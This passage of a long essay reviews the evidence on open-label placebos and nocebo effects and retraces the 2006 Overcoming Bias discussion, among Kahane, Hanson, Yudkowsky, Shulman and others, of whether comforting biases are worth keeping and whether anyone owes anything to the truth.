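These results cover conditions such as hay fever, fatigue and depression as well as pain, so they are not directly comparable with the 2001 pain figure. They suggest that people can benefit without being deceived about what they are taking. Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population*, also found that open placebos could be better than no treatment for patients and healthy people. But according to Fendel and colleagues, that analysis did not show that open placebos were better than patients' usual treatment.

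The evidence has serious weaknesses. Participants in these trials know which group they are in, so those who get the placebo may be eager to report improvement and those who get nothing may be disappointed. Most trials had fewer than 100 participants, and half lasted a week or less. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the 60 as having a low risk of bias. Earlier meta-analyses of patients found much larger effects, of 0.72 and 0.88, which suggests that the first small trials exaggerated the benefit. Since open placebos had no clear effect on objective outcomes, Glen's worry about politeness applies here too.

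Researchers may also reintroduce false belief through what they tell participants. Most trials used a standard explanation that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically, that a positive attitude is unnecessary and that taking the pills faithfully is important. Trials with at least one of these elements found an average benefit of 0.38, against 0.11 in the few trials without any, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the word "powerful" produces some of the benefit, and the 2001 average is about right, participants are improving partly because researchers exaggerated the placebo effect to them. A trial could test this by telling one group that the effect is powerful and another that it averages about 6.5 points out of 100.

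A careful person can also benefit from well-founded expectations. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues write that a substantial part of the benefit of many conventional treatments comes from the same psychological and brain processes as placebo effects. Someone who takes a proven painkiller and has good reason to trust it can benefit both from the drug and from expecting it to work. This makes the first of Kahane's replies stronger than he allowed. Careful people miss out mainly when no treatment has good evidence behind it, as is still the case for some chronic pain.

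### Do credulous people get more relief?

Kahane assumed that credulous people respond more to placebos, but there is little evidence for this. *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects* summarises earlier findings that agreeable people, who tend to be cooperative, empathetic and trusting, respond more, while people prone to anxiety and anger respond less. But trusting people are not necessarily credulous, since they may have good grounds for their trust, such as a doctor's record of usually being right. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that attempts to identify a general type of "placebo responder" have mostly failed. In their own experiment, though, people who got more placebo relief from heat pain also tended to get more from pressure pain.

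*Effects of Open-Label Placebos on State Anxiety and Glucocorticoid Stress Responses* gives some support to the idea that belief matters. In this stress experiment, an openly given placebo made no overall difference, but among those who took it, people who believed strongly in placebos had less anxiety and a smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol than people who believed in them little. The strong believers also scored higher on agreeableness and openness. Their belief was not necessarily credulous, since placebos do seem to have some effect.

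Two years after his post, Kahane helped to test whether religious belief can relieve pain. He and Shackel, another contributor to the blog, co-wrote *An fMRI study measuring analgesia enhanced by religion as a belief system* with Wiech, Farias and others (2008). The researchers gave painful electric shocks to 12 practising Catholics and 12 atheists and agnostics while they looked at either a painting of the Virgin Mary or a similar-looking portrait by Leonardo da Vinci. The Catholics rated the shocks as less painful when they looked at the Virgin Mary. The non-believers liked the Leonardo better, but it did not reduce their pain.

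The Catholics did not report significantly less pain overall than the non-believers, though with only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It suggests that a belief can relieve pain when something brings it to mind, but not that believers generally suffer less. It also does not show that the relief depends on the belief being false or badly supported.

The evidence on nocebo effects has changed more since 2006. In *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects* (2025), Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues told 104 healthy people that electrical stimulation could raise or lower their sensitivity to pain. The stimulation was fake, but the researchers made it convincing by secretly changing the heat they applied during training. When they later applied the same heat each time, expecting relief lowered pain ratings by 4.2 points out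 of 100, while expecting more pain raised them by 11.3. A week later the effects were 4.6 and 8.9 points. At these sizes, it would take about two to three expectations of relief to offset one expectation of more pain.

Kahane's second reply works only if the people who gain from placebos are also the ones who lose from nocebos. Kunkel and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two effects on the first day (0.34) but none a week later (0.01). *The neural dynamics of positive and negative expectations of pain* reports a correlation of 0.30 among 50 people, though in that experiment the two effects were about the same size, with 6.5 points of relief and 5.4 points of extra pain. So Kahane's remark that there was "no evidence" is out of date. But neither experiment measured credulity, or how often people form hopeful and fearful expectations in daily life, so the claim that gains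 and losses balance out is still unproven.

### Can people correct bias selectively?

Kahane's post ends by asking whether we can correct bias selectively if it is beneficial in some areas. His choice of reply implies that we cannot do this with credulity. In *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, people who thought less analytically and held more paranormal beliefs were more credulous, which fits the idea of a general vice. But analytic thinking explained only 3.8% of the differences in credulity, so people could still be careful about some things and gullible about others. The training experiments described earlier also reduced particular biases without making people unbiased in general. They did not test whether someone who has noticed a comforting bias can decide to keep it and still enjoy the comfort.

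Correcting only some biases can go wrong even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Suppose an operation has a 50% chance of relieving a patient's pain. She is too impressed by her surgeon, which adds 20 percentage points to her estimate, but she also dreads hospitals, which subtracts 15. Her estimate is 55%, only five points too high. Overcoming only her dread would raise it to 70%, and correcting only her view of the surgeon would lower it to 35%. Either change would make her less accurate, although making both would bring her to 50%. When two errors pull in opposite directions, removing one helps only if it is more than twice as large as the other.

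Two days after Kahane's post, Hanson published "Seen vs. Unseen Biases", which does not mention Kahane. LessWrong summarizes the post as a warning about partial debiasing, but Hanson was mainly worried that people would defend easily seen biases by claiming that they make up for others that nobody has demonstrated. The text is reproduced in *Our Thinking*, a collection on Arjun Panickssery's website.

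His main example was a study of schizophrenia drugs, which found that an older drug cost up to 30% less than newer ones with no apparent difference in safety or effectiveness. Doctors feared that insurers would therefore restrict which drugs they could prescribe. They argued that they needed the freedom to judge each patient's circumstances, but no clinical trial had shown that this judgement improved results on average, and there was good reason to think that doctors paid too little attention to price. Hanson also recalled that when he told an investment adviser that people like him lose money for their clients on average, the adviser replied that none of his clients were average.

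In the comments, Hanson agreed that anyone who is sure an unseen bias exists should correct for it, and said the question is how sure they can be. By this standard, the patient should not keep her dread of hospitals just because it might cancel out another error. She would need evidence that she overrates her surgeon, such as the surgeon's record with similar patients, and with it she could correct both errors.

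## Do we owe anything to the truth? The discussion under the placebo post

The comments under *Bias, Well-Being, and the Placebo Effect* soon moved on from placebos. Most of the longer ones discussed Kahane's opening question, why anyone should want truer beliefs that make them less happy. The surviving copy no longer shows who wrote which comment, but the main commenters addressed each other by name and referred to their own earlier remarks, which is enough to tell most of them apart.

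### Three reasons for seeking truth

Yudkowsky had already given his answer in *Why Truth? And…*, which appeared on 27 November 2006 according to *Seq Rerun Why truth?*, a later repost. He named curiosity, practical use and morality as motives for seeking truth, each of which leads people to different questions. A curious person picks questions she enjoys, and may prefer a hard one because it is more fun. Someone with a practical aim picks questions whose answers could change what she does, such as whether the nearest shop has chocolate milk. Someone who sees truth-seeking as a duty picks the truths she thinks most important, and is more likely to insist that other people look for them too.

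In *Epistemic Goals and Values*, Grimm (2008) similarly contrasts a traveller's need to know when her flight leaves with a purely intellectual interest in the truth. Yudkowsky thought the practical motive had one advantage over curiosity, which is that it reveals mistakes. If an aeroplane falls out of the sky, its designers learn that something was wrong with their thinking.

He was suspicious of morality as a motive. People who learn a bad way of thinking as a duty can reach the wrong answer and then protest that they behaved properly. His example was Spock from *Star Trek*, who gives the odds of survival to four significant figures and is nearly always wrong. But of the three motives, only morality gives a reason to someone who is content with her illusions, has no curiosity and would gain nothing from the truth.

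Under Kahane's post, Yudkowsky wrote that either practical use or morality would be enough to motivate him, but that he didn't know whether curiosity alone would be. But in the revised version of his essay *Why Truth?*, he calls curiosity the most foundational of the three motives.

### Is a horror of bias more than a preference?

Hanson had written in the thread that he felt "horrified and violated in the most intimate way" to discover that his mind lied to him. A commenter, Jamess, thought this made him a bad candidate for exploring his own biases, because the pain might lead him to give up or to overlook what he found. Hanson compared himself to a man with an unusual dislike of bugs who learns that his house is full of them. Such a man might prefer hunting them down, despite some unpleasant encounters, to pretending they weren't there.

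Kahane asked what kind of claim Hanson was making. If it was a strong personal preference, it gave a reason only to Hanson and the few people who shared it. But Hanson seemed to him to be saying that self-deception was a serious evil in itself, which might outweigh any happiness it brought. Kahane also wondered whether self-deception was really what Hanson minded. Many biases don't involve it, and Kahane suspected that Hanson would dislike it just as much if doctors routinely lied to him to exploit the placebo effect. Hanson would not be deceiving himself then, so he may have been objecting to losing control over whether his beliefs were true.

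Hanson replied that he didn't know how to distinguish a strong preference from a belief about moral truth, and doubted that anyone could in practice. He was also less comfortable than Yudkowsky with claiming that their goals were good for everyone, since the two of them might just have odd preferences or be in odd situations. He suggested that evolution had probably given most people roughly the right amount of bias, at least for our ancestors' environment.

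Yudkowsky thought this argument covered very little. It applies only to biases that evolved because they were useful, not to side effects of something else. Even the useful ones evolved to help people have children, not to make them happy. We also evolved to get used to good fortune, so it soon stops pleasing us. A tribal chief who sincerely wants to help others might leave more descendants by abusing his power, but that would defeat his aims. Finally, modern life is very different from the conditions in which these biases evolved.

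These are good reasons not to rely on evolution for our happiness, but they don't answer Hanson's more modest doubt. Yudkowsky conceded that the right path for him might not be right for every human being in their current situation, though he still thought humanity should strive to overcome bias in the long run. The writer Julia Galef takes a middle position in Preposterous Universe's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*. She has never heard a good enough defence of the claim that everyone is always better off seeing the truth, but she is fairly confident that people would benefit from seeking the truth somewhat more than they do by default.

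### What Shulman thought he gained

Carl Shulman shared Hanson's repugnance and added practical reasons. He wrote that overconfident people may earn more, but they, especially men, also trade shares too often and get lower returns. Judging dangers from statistics had helped him choose sensible precautions, though other people can react badly to someone who is relaxed about sharks and terrorism. Research on happiness had led him to expect less from a higher income and to put his effort elsewhere.

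Shulman also gave all his donations to whichever cause he expected to do the most good. He thought the warm feeling from dozens of small gifts would bring more pleasure, but he preferred to have a real effect. Giving this way may also hurt a donor socially. *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, 80,000 Hours' 2018 interview with Hanson, discusses donors who tell everyone that their charity is the most effective, and who may come across as holier than thou. Strangers get most of the benefit from Shulman's accuracy about charities, so adding up its effects on his own happiness would miss the main reason for it.

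Shulman also worried about overvaluing rationality. A physicist can do excellent work while believing that Jesus rose from the dead, so general rationality might matter less than Shulman assumed for practical projects such as creating "Friendly AI". He had spent several hundred dollars preparing for a bird flu pandemic, and feared that he now overestimated the risk because a pandemic would prove him more rational than people who had not prepared. He had also recently turned against low-skilled immigration, although most economists he respected disagreed and the view matched a known bias against outsiders. He wondered whether he had changed his mind partly to show himself that he could. He wrote that all this made him wish for an Archimedean point.

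His bird flu example is also relevant to "Pascalian Meditations", because it shows how wanting to overcome bias can itself bias a person. Someone who wants to think of herself as unbiased has a motive to accept any conclusion that would make her look unbiased.

### Kahane's contrast with morality

Yudkowsky admitted he felt morally indignant that people were even discussing a compromise with bias. Truth seemed to be a "sacred" value to him, and he was not sure there was anything wrong with that, unless it stopped him from considering whether a particular bias was worth fighting with limited resources. He didn't see why happiness should settle the matter, since cocaine also makes people happy and some happiness requires giving up too much.

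Kahane answered that he had never meant happiness to be a decisive argument, but that it was an argument, and its strength depended on how much we value happiness and true belief. He then compared truth-seeking with morality. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Morality can require people to sacrifice some of their own good.
2. It is not plausible that we must make such sacrifices merely for the sake of true belief.
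3. So avoiding bias has to make a person's own life better in some significant way, and where it does not, the case for it is weaker.
4. A better life need not be a happier one, because there may be more to well-being than feeling happy.

The fourth premise makes the position less selfish and less hedonistic than it first sounds. A woman may be happy because she believes her friends love her, when they only want her money. She is missing something she cares about even if she never finds out, so learning the truth could be good for her even though it would hurt. Kahane thought there was something in truth-seeking "for us", and had hoped the discussion would show what it was.

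He did not argue for the second premise, and Yudkowsky did not argue against it, though he would deny it if he holds truth sacred in the full sense. Suppose a surgeon believes that 2% of his operations lead to complications, but he has never added up his records, and the true figure is 6%. A colleague across town has a rate of 2% with similar patients. If he operates on 100 people a year, about four more of them suffer complications than if he had referred them all to her. His error lets him sleep well, and correcting it would reduce his peace of mind and his income.

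Kahane's third premise implies that the surgeon has only a weak case for checking his records, since checking would probably make his own life worse. That is clearly wrong. Kahane has a good answer, which is that the surgeon owes the sacrifice to his patients and not to the truth. Morality requires him to protect them, and he can't do that without knowing his complication rate. The second premise therefore survives, but the third does not follow from it, because people can also have reason to avoid bias for the sake of others. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Why truth?* made a similar case, arguing that true beliefs lead to better actions and that we need not posit any "intrinsic value". Yudkowsky's moral motive already covered this argument, because it included the belief that truth-seeking is useful to society and therefore everyone's duty.

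We can test whether the surgeon owes anything to the truth itself by imagining a case in which no patients are at stake. Suppose he has retired, none of his former patients needs a warning, and he burns the records unread so that he can go on thinking well of his career. Kahane could say that the surgeon has missed something of value but wronged nobody, which seems more plausible than saying he has failed in a duty to the truth. Such cases are rare, though, and hard for the person involved to recognise. If the surgeon still advises younger colleagues, his false belief may harm someone, and he can't judge how likely that is without the records.

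A participant in the August 2007 discussion on Econlib argued that people with any values would want true beliefs, because they care about what actually happens. Another asked, "What if they valued having incorrect beliefs?" A surgeon who wanted above all to feel competent would be an example. An argument from his own values would not persuade him to seek the truth, but he would still owe that to his patients.

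Kahane also compared truth-seeking to morality. Good people may suffer for being good, and many religions deal with this by promising heaven and threatening hell. He suggested, only as an empirical possibility, that devout truth-seekers might have the same problem, with no heaven to compensate them. In May 2010 Econlib (2010) used Hanson as an example, suggesting that if people who believe they are being cured are easier to cure, medical sceptics like him may be right and "likely to suffer for it".

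### Could anyone choose to be biased?

Kahane was more sceptical than the others that people can choose to deceive themselves. He thought a truly good person can't decide to become a little more evil because it would be useful, and that the same is true of becoming stupid or self-deceived. Yudkowsky endorsed Kahane's fourth reply, that nobody can be credulous only where it helps. Yudkowsky wrote that once you have learned to see a bias, you see it "as a matter of perception, not deliberation", though the evidence on the bias blind spot suggests otherwise.

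Yudkowsky also asked how anyone would make the choice. Either she accurately judges the consequences of being biased, or a bias distorts her judgement. He argued that by the time she consciously asks the question, she knows too much to return to naive belief, and that a happy life built on error is fragile because one decision not to see a doctor can destroy it.

His most general argument was that an illusion may make someone happier than simply giving it up would, but still leave her far less happy than she could be. He compared this to a choice between being poor and healthy or rich and sick, when being rich and healthy might also be possible. This is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that truth-seekers reach them. Suppose a woman's happiness is 7 out of 10 with an illusion and 5 without it, and that years of effort after giving it up might raise it to 8. If failure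 would leave her at 5, she needs more than a two-thirds chance of success for giving up the illusion to raise her expected happiness, even ignoring the years in between.

An alternative to false belief is sometimes easy to find. A reader of the revised *Why Truth?* asked about a job applicant who performs better because she overrates her chances. Another replied that we should ask how the false belief helps her. If it helps by making her look confident, something else might do the same. If nothing else would, or if the other methods took more effort, self-deception might be the easiest option. Placebos given openly may be such an alternative for pain.

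A commenter whom Hanson addressed as "Nick" suggested keeping two modes, one ruthlessly truth-seeking and the other "more playful, naive, and trusting". A person would enter the trusting mode for a while, rather than be biased about some topics and not others. Nick asked whether there was any more sin in this than in sleeping and dreaming. He was probably Bostrom, since Kahane called Bostrom just "Nick" in the earlier thread on defining bias, where Shackel seems to have signed himself "Nick S".

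Hanson agreed that he would have to accept some compartmentalisation, because he lacked the resources to overcome every bias. He would look for bugs more often in his bed and kitchen than elsewhere. But this divides life by topic, and Nick had said he did not mean that. It is harder to say whether someone in the trusting mode really believes what comforts her. If she is only playing along, as people do with a film, she has no false belief, but she may get less comfort. If she does believe it, she may see no reason to switch back when she finds a lump that a doctor should examine. She could reduce that danger by deciding in advance when to switch.

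Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that tolerating an error stops people from learning to notice new ones. He saw vigilance as more like a muscle than a budget, so using it on small matters could leave a person with more for large ones. Readers of *Constant Vigilance*, a 2014 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, later discussed the same comparison, and one objected that weightlifters have exercises that build strength quickly and reliably, but nobody has such exercises for rationality.

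Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, which *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking* dates to 14 September 2007. He repeated several of his arguments from the 2006 thread, along with the story of a friend who had told him that the happiness of stupidity is not overrated, but he did not mention Kahane or the thread. *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking*, a related post that also draws on George Orwell, cites an August 2007 post by Cowen instead.

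*Doublethink* gave the new example of a driver who overrates his skill and doesn't wear a seat belt. To judge whether his peace of mind is worth the danger, he would need to know how well he really drives, and by then it would be too late to deceive himself. A commenter objected that people can judge rationally under uncertainty without knowing the detailed consequences. The driver could, for example, look up how often overconfident drivers crash without measuring his own skill.

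Yudkowsky also argued that people cannot decide to believe they will win the lottery. His argument is convincing for direct choices of belief, but in 2006 Hanson had told Kahane that they were mostly discussing indirect choice, in which people choose habits that encourage or discourage bias. Someone who spends evenings with admirers and avoids critics, for example, may come to think too well of himself without deciding to.

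Another commenter on *Doublethink*, writing as one of the blog's authors, accepted that avoiding bias is not always worthwhile. He thought it was worthwhile on the topics the blog emphasised, because that is where people's evolved sense of when they can safely be biased is least reliable as a guide to what is good for society. By that reasoning, the surgeon should count his complications, but a patient with a headache could reasonably choose not to question her hopes.
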